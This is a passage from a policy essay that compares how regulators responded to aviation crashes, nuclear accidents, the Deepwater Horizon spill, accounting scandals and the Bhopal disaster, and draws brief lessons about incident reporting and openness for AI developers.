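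According to the NTSB, the US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible confusion. The NTSB did not accept this and listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing cause of the crash. Linda Connell, who later directed the reporting system that grew out of the accident, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that United had warned the FAA, which "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

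So a regulator can receive good information and still do nothing, as one would expect from Baumgartner's account of busy officials. Better sharing between airlines might have saved Flight 514 even without action by the regulator, because a TWA pilot who had read United's notice would probably have asked the controller about the altitude. Another crew did ask, about half an hour before the crash, and landed safely.

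The FAA's response to the crash was fairly narrow. It clarified the instructions for controllers and pilots, and required large airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground. These measures fit the cause well. The industry had no national system for sharing near misses at the time, so a proportionate response evidently does not require earlier openness.

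### How the reporting system works

In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report hazards and offered to waive some penalties for those who did. Connell says the FAA had received no reports after six months. William Reynard, who ran the later reporting system from 1980 to 1996, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation did not trust the FAA with their confessions because it could punish them. The pilots' union wanted somebody else to receive the reports, so the FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to do it.

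NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone in aviation can send it a report. Staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the names attached. Otherwise, an analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people or companies involved, and returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name without keeping a copy. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

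The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity means the FAA will not use the report as evidence against her. Transactional immunity means the FAA will not penalise her for the event itself, even if it learns of the event from another source.

Suppose a pilot mistakenly flies 500 feet below her assigned altitude, and the FAA discovers this from radar records. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she sent NASA a report within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence.

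This safe harbour was originally wider. The FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a dispute over whether pilots needed it at all, and Reynard thinks the programme would have ended if the FAA had kept the broader version. He also thinks a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. If he is right, a government could keep most of its power to punish and still receive honest reports, as long as it never used the reports as evidence.

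NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports, which have led to over 8,150 alerts. NASA says the system also supplied much of the evidence for the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from chatting or doing paperwork during critical parts of a flight. The rule is the kind of targeted regulation that advocates of AI incident reporting hope for. However, NASA is describing its own programme, and it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

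The reports are also poor evidence of how often things go wrong. NASA warns in *ASRS* that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. A rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard of the reporting system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can report only what they notice and understand. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wings met the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

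This happened to a Lion Air plane in Indonesia in October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane, counteracted MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that the log could have helped the second crew to recognise the problem. As at Dulles, the crew that crashed had not been told how another crew had survived the same failure shortly before.

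Boeing had concealed much more than the captain left out. The committee's Democratic staff concluded that the company had withheld crucial facts from the FAA, airlines and pilots on several occasions. Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Business Jet Traveler lists two other examples from the investigation: an alert meant to warn crews when sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet, and one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator.

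After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots better instructions but let the MAX keep flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane within two days, and the United States followed on the third day.

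The FAA clearly underreacted to the first crash, partly because of Boeing's secrecy. Officials would have had more reason to ground the plane if they had properly understood MCAS, but their own analysis should have worried them anyway. Concealment can thus lead to a response that is too weak and then, after more people die, to a much stronger one.

The grounding lasted 20 months. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that it contributed to billions of dollars in losses for Boeing. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. American regulators have long let manufacturers' own employees carry out many of the checks on new designs. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the act tightened the FAA's supervision of those employees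 and prohibited companies from putting undue pressure on them. Manufacturers must now run formal systems for managing safety risks, and the FAA must review its assumptions about how pilots react in an emergency. Congress also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification.

The law covers much more than MCAS, but the crashes also had causes beyond MCAS. The House staff found faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had followed the rules. If so, a law about flight-control software alone would have left the main weakness in place. The law counts as a repair under the scope test because it was broad where the causes were broad, and Congress did not ban automated flight controls or stop manufacturers from checking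 their own designs.

The other two tests are less informative. Nobody seems to have weighed the law's costs against the crashes it prevented, and there may be too few crashes for anyone ever to do so. Legislators have kept most of the law. The FAA has thanked Congress for extending several of the law's provisions, and Congress included a section reauthorising parts of the law in the 2024 bill that renewed the agency's powers.

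Congress did relax one part of the 2020 law, which barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting its crew. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on condition that the company improve their alerts. The deadline may have been too rigid, or Boeing may have lobbied well. Either way, it was a small part of the law, and the argument that the whole law was an overreaction is weak.

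The existing reporting system did little to moderate the reaction. The Dallas Morning News searched the ASRS database after the second crash and found at least five complaints about the MAX from American pilots, including one who called its flight manual "criminally insufficient". Two described the nose dropping unexpectedly while the autopilot was on, though MCAS does not operate then. The complaints had not led the FAA to ground the plane, and they could now be cited as good evidence that it had missed a warning.

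### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

Nuclear power had a near miss like the one at Dulles. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and cooling water began to escape. A misleading gauge made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, someone realised the valve was open and had it shut. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no serious damage.

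In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that operators who made the same mistake at full power could expose the reactor's core. He proposed new instructions for the company's customers, but an internal disagreement held up his proposal and the customers did not receive them.

On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Pennsylvania. The reactor was running at 97 percent power. The operators again cut back the emergency pumps, and this time the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on people's health, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

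The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had investigated the Davis-Besse incident. As with the approach to Dulles, the regulator knew of a near miss but did not get a warning to the people who needed it. A public account would have given outside engineers a chance to notice the danger, but few people could have interpreted it, so a direct warning to the other operators would almost certainly have been more useful.

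After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and drew up a long list of requirements for every US reactor. Many addressed the accident's causes directly, including better training, clearer control rooms and a direct way to tell whether a relief valve was open. Others went further, such as new emergency planning rules that required evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant. Local officials on Long Island helped block the Shoreham plant by refusing to take part in the planning. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially.

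The NRC's later decisions suggest that its response to Three Mile Island included some overreaction, although the retraining and the new instruments were overdue. In 1985 it decided that most new requirements for existing plants would have to improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. In 2003 it stopped requiring equipment to remove hydrogen from reactor buildings, a requirement it had strengthened after the accident, because the equipment would do little in the accidents that mattered most.

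It is harder to say how much the response to Three Mile Island hurt the industry. Construction became much slower and more expensive in the 1980s, and CNAS treats the accident as a case of one incident stifling an industry. But Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that construction costs had already more than doubled for American reactors finished before the accident. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, when growth in demand for electricity slowed, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. The accident therefore explains only part of the decline, and regulation was only one of the ways it contributed.

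### Hostages of each other

The new rules applied to every operator, including those with a different reactor design and a clean record. Utility executives concluded that another accident anywhere might end the whole industry, and within nine months they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees (1994) named his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger.

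INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant for a week or two. The teams grade the plant, and INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly faces colleagues who know that his mistakes could ruin them. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO separately collects reports of near misses and circulates the lessons, which is the step that failed after Davis-Besse.

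Rees thought this had transformed the industry's attitude to safety, though he emphasised that INPO depends on the NRC. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. Peer pressure worked much better once the government had shown that it would act. INPO told the utility's directors that their management was at fault, and the top executives soon left.

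American reactors became more reliable, producing about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. INPO contributed to this, but so did the NRC's training rules and the deregulation of electricity markets in the 1990s, which made idle reactors more costly for their owners.

Davis-Besse showed the limits of peer review. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure. INPO's reviewers had missed it for years. The owner, FirstEnergy, had also misled the NRC about its inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC kept the plant shut for two years and ordered closer inspections of the lids of similar reactors. Unlike in 1980, it did not impose broad new requirements on the industry. This was a proportionate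 response to a serious near miss, even though the company had concealed the problem.

### Three responses to Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off its power, causing three reactors to melt down. Governments around the world learned of the accident on the same day and saw the same pictures, so their responses are easier to compare than responses to different accidents.

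The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a history of deception. In 2002 it admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, and by the following spring it had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike Fukushima Daiichi, far higher than the plant was designed to withstand. TEPCO told the regulator of this estimate only four days before the disaster. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament later called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulator and the government.

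The accident also affected Japan's other operators. When their reactors closed for routine maintenance, local leaders and the government would not let them restart, and by May 2012 all of the country's reactors were idle. Two ran again for about a year. Parliament replaced the discredited regulator, and the new one issued much stricter rules in 2013. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted.

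Japan's utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in the country's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, because people used less heating in cold weather. Those cities hold about 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country had the same death rate, the total would be about 4,500. That is more than the paper attributes to the accident itself, in which most deaths resulted from the evacuation rather than radiation.

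Their estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution and any accidents that the shutdown prevented. It also doesn't show that Japan should have kept every reactor running. Many reactors faced the same threat of earthquakes and tsunamis, and nobody could rely on the old regulator's assurances, so a pause to check the plants was reasonable. Keeping nearly all of them shut for years probably caused more deaths than it prevented, though a severe accident near a large city could have changed that balance.

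Germany had 17 reactors and no tsunami risk comparable to Japan's. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' working lives by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident, it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, but that summer parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022.

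Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They used hourly data to predict how German power plants would have run without the closures, and found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the paper gave a higher estimate of about $12 billion a year, including the cost of roughly 1,100 additional deaths annually.

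By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima, or roughly one every 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have had such an accident about once in 700 years. If it cost €400 billion, closing them would save an expected €0.6 billion a year. For the closures to justify even the lower estimate of their cost, €3 billion a year, the accident would have to cost about €2 trillion, or German reactors, which were probably safer than the world average, would have to be several times more dangerous.

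The closures therefore look like an overreaction by both the cost test and the scope test. But Fukushima was probably not the only cause. A 2002 law had already scheduled a gradual phase-out, so the 2011 decision partly restored an older policy. Many Germans had also opposed nuclear power for decades and valued ending it for reasons that a calculation of accidents and air pollution leaves out.

In the United States, an NRC task force reported in July 2011 that American plants could safely keep running while improvements were made. In March 2012 the commission ordered operators to prepare for a long loss of power, install better gauges on the pools that hold used fuel, and, at reactors like those at Fukushima, improve the vents that relieve pressure. The industry met the first order mainly by buying portable pumps and generators, some of which it keeps at two national depots. The programme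 cost about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million per reactor, and the NRC did not order any plant to close. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against requiring plants to withstand the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had identified, a decision that critics reasonably called an underreaction.

American engineers had studied the loss of all power for decades, and the NRC had required plants to prepare for a short blackout since 1988, so officials could add to an existing plan. This fits the last step of the claim about AI, that regulators who understand a failure can write a rule for it. But American voters were also calmer. In Gallup's polls, 57 percent favoured nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later, although very few voters can have known anything about INPO or the NRC's studies.

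### Concealment and collective blame

The MAX and Fukushima both suggest that concealment makes the response to an accident stricter. TEPCO's 2002 scandal is better evidence in one respect, because nobody had been hurt and the deception alone caused 17 reactors to shut for checks. After the 2011 accident, TEPCO did not restart a reactor until 2026, later than most Japanese operators. But the type of reactor may explain some of that delay, because TEPCO's remaining plant used the same general type as Fukushima, and other companies' reactors of that type also restarted late.

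In these cases, much of the added strictness was proportionate. If a company has falsified its inspections, the regulator no longer knows whether its reactors are safe and has good reason to check. The 2020 aviation law required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and Boeing's conduct had shown that this was necessary. An AI developer that hides its failures may also face stricter rules because it has given regulators good reason to impose them.

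Concealment also does not always widen the regulatory response. Metropolitan Edison, which ran Three Mile Island, had falsified leak tests before the accident, but it was not convicted until 1984, after the NRC had imposed most of its new requirements. FirstEnergy's deception in 2002 led to a large penalty for the company and a narrow rule for other operators. That response was probably narrower than the one after Fukushima mainly because FirstEnergy's reactor had not melted down.

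The evidence that one company's failure leads to rules for others is stronger. Every American reactor had to meet the requirements that followed Three Mile Island, and Germany closed plants after the Fukushima accident, which their owners had done nothing to cause. German operators had not always been open with the public. Vattenfall handled a 2007 fire at its Krümmel plant so badly that the head of its German business lost his job. But better communication probably would not have saved the industry in 2011, when Merkel's coalition faced an important state election within weeks and the anti-nuclear Greens were gaining support.

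Responses in countries far from the accident seem to have depended more on earlier opinions of nuclear power than on how open local operators were. Italy, which had no working reactors, voted overwhelmingly against building any in a referendum that June.

### Systems that depend on secrecy

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because it removes their names from the reports. Nuclear operators accept criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because it is kept from the public. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group that campaigned against nuclear power, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to release reports that INPO had given it in confidence. INPO said it would stop sharing the reports voluntarily if the NRC released them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, partly to protect the flow of information to the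 government.

The campaigners also had a good argument. If INPO knows that a plant near a city is badly run, residents have an interest in knowing too, and secrecy makes it easier for a regulator to ignore the problem. NASA warns that companies running their own confidential schemes may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. TEPCO was dishonest despite belonging to an international association of nuclear operators modelled on INPO.

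ASRS falls between notification and public disclosure, since NASA publishes some of the reports without names. About 7 percent of them appeared online in 2018, according to AOPA. But the public rarely reads them, so their effect is closer to that of notification. If aviation gets well-fitted rules after a crash, it is more likely because officials and engineers know how planes fail than because passengers have read about near misses and expect some crashes. The same is true of American nuclear power. These two industries therefore support the idea that informed regulators respond better, which might also be true of AI, but they provide little evidence about whether openness makes the public less shocked.

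When journalists did look through the ASRS records, their reporting was not especially calming. InvestigateWest reported that the published records alone contained more than 130 near-mishaps and lapses on an average day, most of them unknown to passengers, and that NASA received about five times as many reports. The FAA handles about 45,000 flights a day, so that is roughly one for every 350 flights, and many of the lapses were minor. A reader who saw only the daily count could not tell that American airlines were among the safest in the world.

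## Oil drilling, accounting and chemicals: laws written after disasters

Few industries have anything as good as NASA's reporting system or INPO. American oil drillers, accountants and chemical makers had nothing as good when disasters happened in their industries, and in each industry some people knew of dangers that the public had never heard of. New rules followed, and researchers have had years to study them.

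The main weakness of comparing AI with these industries is that they were chosen because they had disasters. Any industry that avoided a harsh law by being open would be missing from the list, so these cases cannot show how often openness prevents such laws. They are better evidence of how governments treat industries that kept secrets, and of whether the resulting rules were excessive.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

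In December 2009, gas surged up a well in the North Sea while a crew working for the drilling contractor Transocean was replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater. The crew had tested the barrier that held back the gas and thought it was sound. The barrier failed, but they shut the well in time. Transocean drew up a presentation warning that tested barriers can fail, and in April 2010 it sent an advisory to its rigs in the North Sea. A presidential commission later found that neither had reached the crew of Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

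On 20 April 2010, that crew was also replacing mud with seawater in a BP well, after wrongly concluding that the well had passed a pressure test. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well, failed. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days.

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), commissioned studies in 2002 and 2004 that questioned whether blowout preventers could cut drill pipe in deep water. Few politicians were paying attention. Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted 41 congressional hearings, excluding those on budgets, at which MMS staff testified between 1996 and 2009. Only one included much discussion of regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land.

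The industry's reassuring safety record was accurate, but it was a poor guide to the risks in the much deeper water companies had moved into. Offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, less than a third of what they spilled in the decade before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". An AI developer's years of releasing harmless chatbots would likewise be a poor guide to the risks of releasing agents.

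In May 2010 the Department of the Interior banned new wells in water more than 500 feet deep for six months and made operators who were already drilling there stop. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the ban as too broad, and an appeals court sided with him. In July the department replaced it with a ban based on the type of blowout preventer a rig used, which had much the same effect. It lifted this ban in October, about six weeks early. But companies had to meet new requirements before drilling, and the regulator did not approve another deepwater well until the end of February 2011. The judge also struck down an early set of safety requirements because the agency had skipped the public consultation required by law.

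The drilling ban may have been somewhat excessive, though not by enough for anyone to be sure. A federal estimate in September 2010 put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and about $1.8 billion in spending by drillers. The spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion. On those figures, the ban would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of another such spill by about 3 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a pause of a few months, given that nothing like this spill had happened in American waters before. But companies postponed much of the spending rather than cancelling it, and any improvements they made during the pause would have kept reducing the risk afterwards.

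The lasting safety rules fit the causes better. One required companies to have a formal system for managing hazards, which the American Petroleum Institute already recommended and the MMS had been working towards since 2006. Others set standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventer testing. The 2016 well-control rule combined many of these requirements and added others, including a second set of shears to cut the pipe and real-time well monitoring.

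The Trump administration loosened the well-control rule in 2019, though by the regulator's own count it left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged. Harvard EELP's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020), a critical account, notes that the regulator had by then reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from safety requirements. In 2018 the regulator had also stopped requiring independent experts to certify that certain production equipment would work in extreme conditions. The Biden administration restored some of the well-control provisions in 2023. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) reports that the Interior Department proposed relaxing a separate rule for the Arctic in August 2026, the second time a Trump administration had tried to do so.

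These reversals are weak evidence that the original rules were excessive, since they followed elections and lobbying more than any new finding about wells.

The most dramatic response to the spill was the break-up of the MMS. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that Interior Secretary Ken Salazar thought these missions conflicted. A month after the explosion, he announced that three separate bodies would take them over.

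Carrigan found that the break-up changed little in practice. The royalty collectors already worked separately, in Colorado. The new leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans office and shared a computer system, and one official said that staff could "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Before the spill, several bills in Congress had proposed giving the agency more functions, mostly to improve royalty collection. The break-up also did not address bad management in the industry, which the presidential commission called the "clear root cause", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017).

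Carrigan thinks a symbolic reform like this can be useful. It satisfies the demand for action, costs little and is easy to undo, so it gives people time to calm down and work out what they want. If he is right, governments can avoid overreacting without any openness from the industry. He acknowledges the danger that people will believe the problem is fixed.

Harvard EELP took the break-up more seriously, arguing in 2020 that a separate safety bureau made it harder for any administration to put drilling ahead of safety. But in July 2026 the government merged the leasing and safety bureaus back together, citing safety and efficiency (Department of the Interior, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*). Democrats and environmentalists objected that this undid a key reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

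Congress did very little about safety. The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have written the reorganisation into law, but it went no further. Congress also never enacted several of the presidential commission's proposals, including protection for whistleblowers, more time for officials to review exploration plans, and industry fees to pay for environmental science and regulatory review. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 was about a twentieth of the size, but it led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

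Public alarm had faded by the time legislators might have acted. In March 2010, Gallup found that Americans prioritised energy production over the environment by 7 percentage points. In May, while oil was spilling into the Gulf, they favoured the environment by 16 points. By March 2011, energy production was ahead again, by 9 points.

The spill was enormous and the industry had failed to pass on a warning, yet the response was a broad but short ban, some well-aimed rules and almost no legislation. Much of the case for openness rests on a fear of harsh and lasting laws, which did not follow this spill. The failure to pass the commission's proposals looks more like underreaction.

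### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. Its published accounts did disclose deals with partnerships managed by a senior officer, but in notes that hardly anyone could follow. A few journalists and investors grew suspicious in 2000 and early 2001. In August 2001 an employee, Sherron Watkins, privately warned the chairman that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". The company went bankrupt that December.

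The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had also anticipated trouble. In 2000 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to stop accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited, because an auditor might be lenient with a client that also paid it for consulting. The firms and their allies in Congress made him settle for a weaker rule. That year Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for other services than for the audit.

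After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a strict law only once a second scandal had broken. In April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild bill, and a tougher one in the Senate faced strong opposition. Then, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had disguised $3.8 billion of expenses. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was close to the Senate's version. Only three House members and no senators voted against it.

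The act set up a board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, and made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Its most expensive part, section 404, required companies to assess their internal controls against error and fraud, and auditors to check the assessment.

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano attacked the act in a 2005 article, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. She argued that Congress had hurriedly adopted old proposals without considering research on whether they worked. Most studies had found, for example, that audits were no worse when the auditor also sold the client other services. Romano would have made such requirements optional. She later made a similar complaint about the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. In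 *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, she blames that law's costly implementation on its political origins.

John Coates of Harvard Law School defended Sarbanes-Oxley in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He thought its most important part was the creation of a board to inspect auditors. Companies paid the costs immediately, while the benefits, such as less fraud and cheaper capital, would take years to appear. He conceded that regulators had applied section 404 too aggressively, but thought they could correct this without repealing anything.

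Section 404 cost more than the SEC had expected. The agency predicted about $91,000 a year for each company, excluding auditors' fees. A business group surveyed 217 companies, most of them large, and found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, including those fees.

The benefits were harder to value. Some economists looked at how share prices moved as the law went through Congress, on the theory that investors would bid prices up if they expected it to do more good than harm. Ivy Zhang found that prices fell in response, while Haidan Li, Morton Pincus and Sonja Rego found that they rose. The law applied to nearly every listed company at once, and markets were swinging for other reasons that summer, so nobody could be sure what prices would have done without it.

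Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) made a better comparison. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying, so Iliev compared companies on either side of that line. Those that had to comply reported their profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended. But compliance lowered the market value of small companies overall, which suggests their shareholders paid more for the protection than it was worth to them. The study could not measure benefits to anyone else, such as greater trust in the stock market.

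For *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved and compliance had become cheaper, but they could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the act, or whether the act had been worth its cost overall. They noted that the act had survived almost intact. Regulators had simplified the section 404 audits in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check. Congress later exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.

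The strongest argument that Congress overreacted is therefore section 404's effect on small companies, which legislators have largely corrected. Romano was right that Congress acted hastily, but a hasty law can turn out to be tolerable, especially when an agency can adjust it.

The Enron case suggests that publication alone is not enough. The clue was in the accounts, but readers could not interpret it, and the auditor they relied on to catch such problems had a reason to ignore them. Congress responded mainly by strengthening the checks on what companies disclose. Thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong had to pay for those checks, just as other reactor operators had to pay for new safety requirements after Three Mile Island.

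### Bhopal and the right to know

In September 1984, safety staff at the American chemical company Union Carbide warned that a runaway reaction could burst the tanks of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid, at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. The company did not send the warning to its subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, which stored the same chemical. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank there and set off such a reaction, and a cloud of gas spread over the city while people slept.

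Thousands of people died within days. Many residents did not know what the plant stored or that breathing through a wet cloth might help. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing warnings about the plant since 1982, to little effect.

Union Carbide assured Americans that its plant in Institute was safe. In August 1985 the plant leaked a different toxic chemical, and more than 100 people went to hospital.

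Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The act required plants to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they kept and to report accidental releases immediately. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical factories release every year. Congress could model the act on right-to-know laws that unions and environmental groups had already won in several states and cities.

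The act set no limit on what a factory could release. This was a mild response to one of the worst industrial disasters in history, partly, no doubt, because the victims were in another country. Congress did not require chemical plants to have accident-prevention programmes until 1990. The industry's own response, Responsible Care, also included a promise of openness.

The inventory seemed to embarrass companies into action. In 1988, shortly before the first figures were due, the chief executive of Monsanto promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent within about four years. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies it studied lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.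 Reported releases fell by nearly half over about a decade.

Some of that fall may not have been real. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with air monitor readings and found that, for some chemicals, the reported drop was larger than the measured one. The inventory also counts chemicals by the pound, though a pound of one may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Still, companies only had to measure and report, so the inventory did not need to prevent much pollution to justify its cost.

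The emergency-planning part of the act has a worse record. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, caused an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had told the state that it kept as much as 270 tons of ammonium nitrate there, but the firefighters did not understand that it might explode. Nearly four years later the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its rules on preventing chemical accidents, but still left ammonium nitrate off the list of chemicals they cover.

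This accident is close to a test of the claim about AI. The company had told officials about the hazard, as the law required, but that neither prevented the deaths nor led to a federal rule that addressed the cause. It is only one case, but it shows that a government can have such information for years without anyone being prepared for an accident.

### When a crisis leads to reform

The table applies the three tests of overreaction to the main rules in each case.

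| Response | Costs and benefits | Fit with the cause | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling ban and safety rules, 2010–2016 | Ban possibly too costly; safety rules uncertain | Ban too broad at first; safety rules close | Well-control rule loosened in 2019 and partly restored in 2023 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Unclear overall; probably poor for investors in small companies | Audit rules close; section 404 reached many sound companies | Small and newly listed companies partly exempted; core intact |
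| Right-to-know act, 1986 | Probably good | Addressed secrecy but not plant safety | Regulators loosened reporting in 2006; Congress restored it in 2009 |

None of the three responses was clearly an overreaction as a whole. The parts that look most like overreaction are the first drilling ban and the treatment of small companies under section 404, and a court, a regulator or Congress soon intervened in each. Underreaction was at least as common in these cases, since offshore workers did not get their whistleblower law and chemical plants went years without accident-prevention rules.

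Carrigan's study of the spill is part of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), which compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to stricter standards, new institutions and demands for more transparency. The editors focused on how rules change after a crisis rather than whether they do, and mostly chose crises that were followed by some change. Their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), warns against assuming that crises always lead to reform. Mass shootings in the United States perhaps did not, and neither did Hurricane Katrina. Reform can also come without a crisis, as in 1990, when Congress set up a programme to reduce acid rain.

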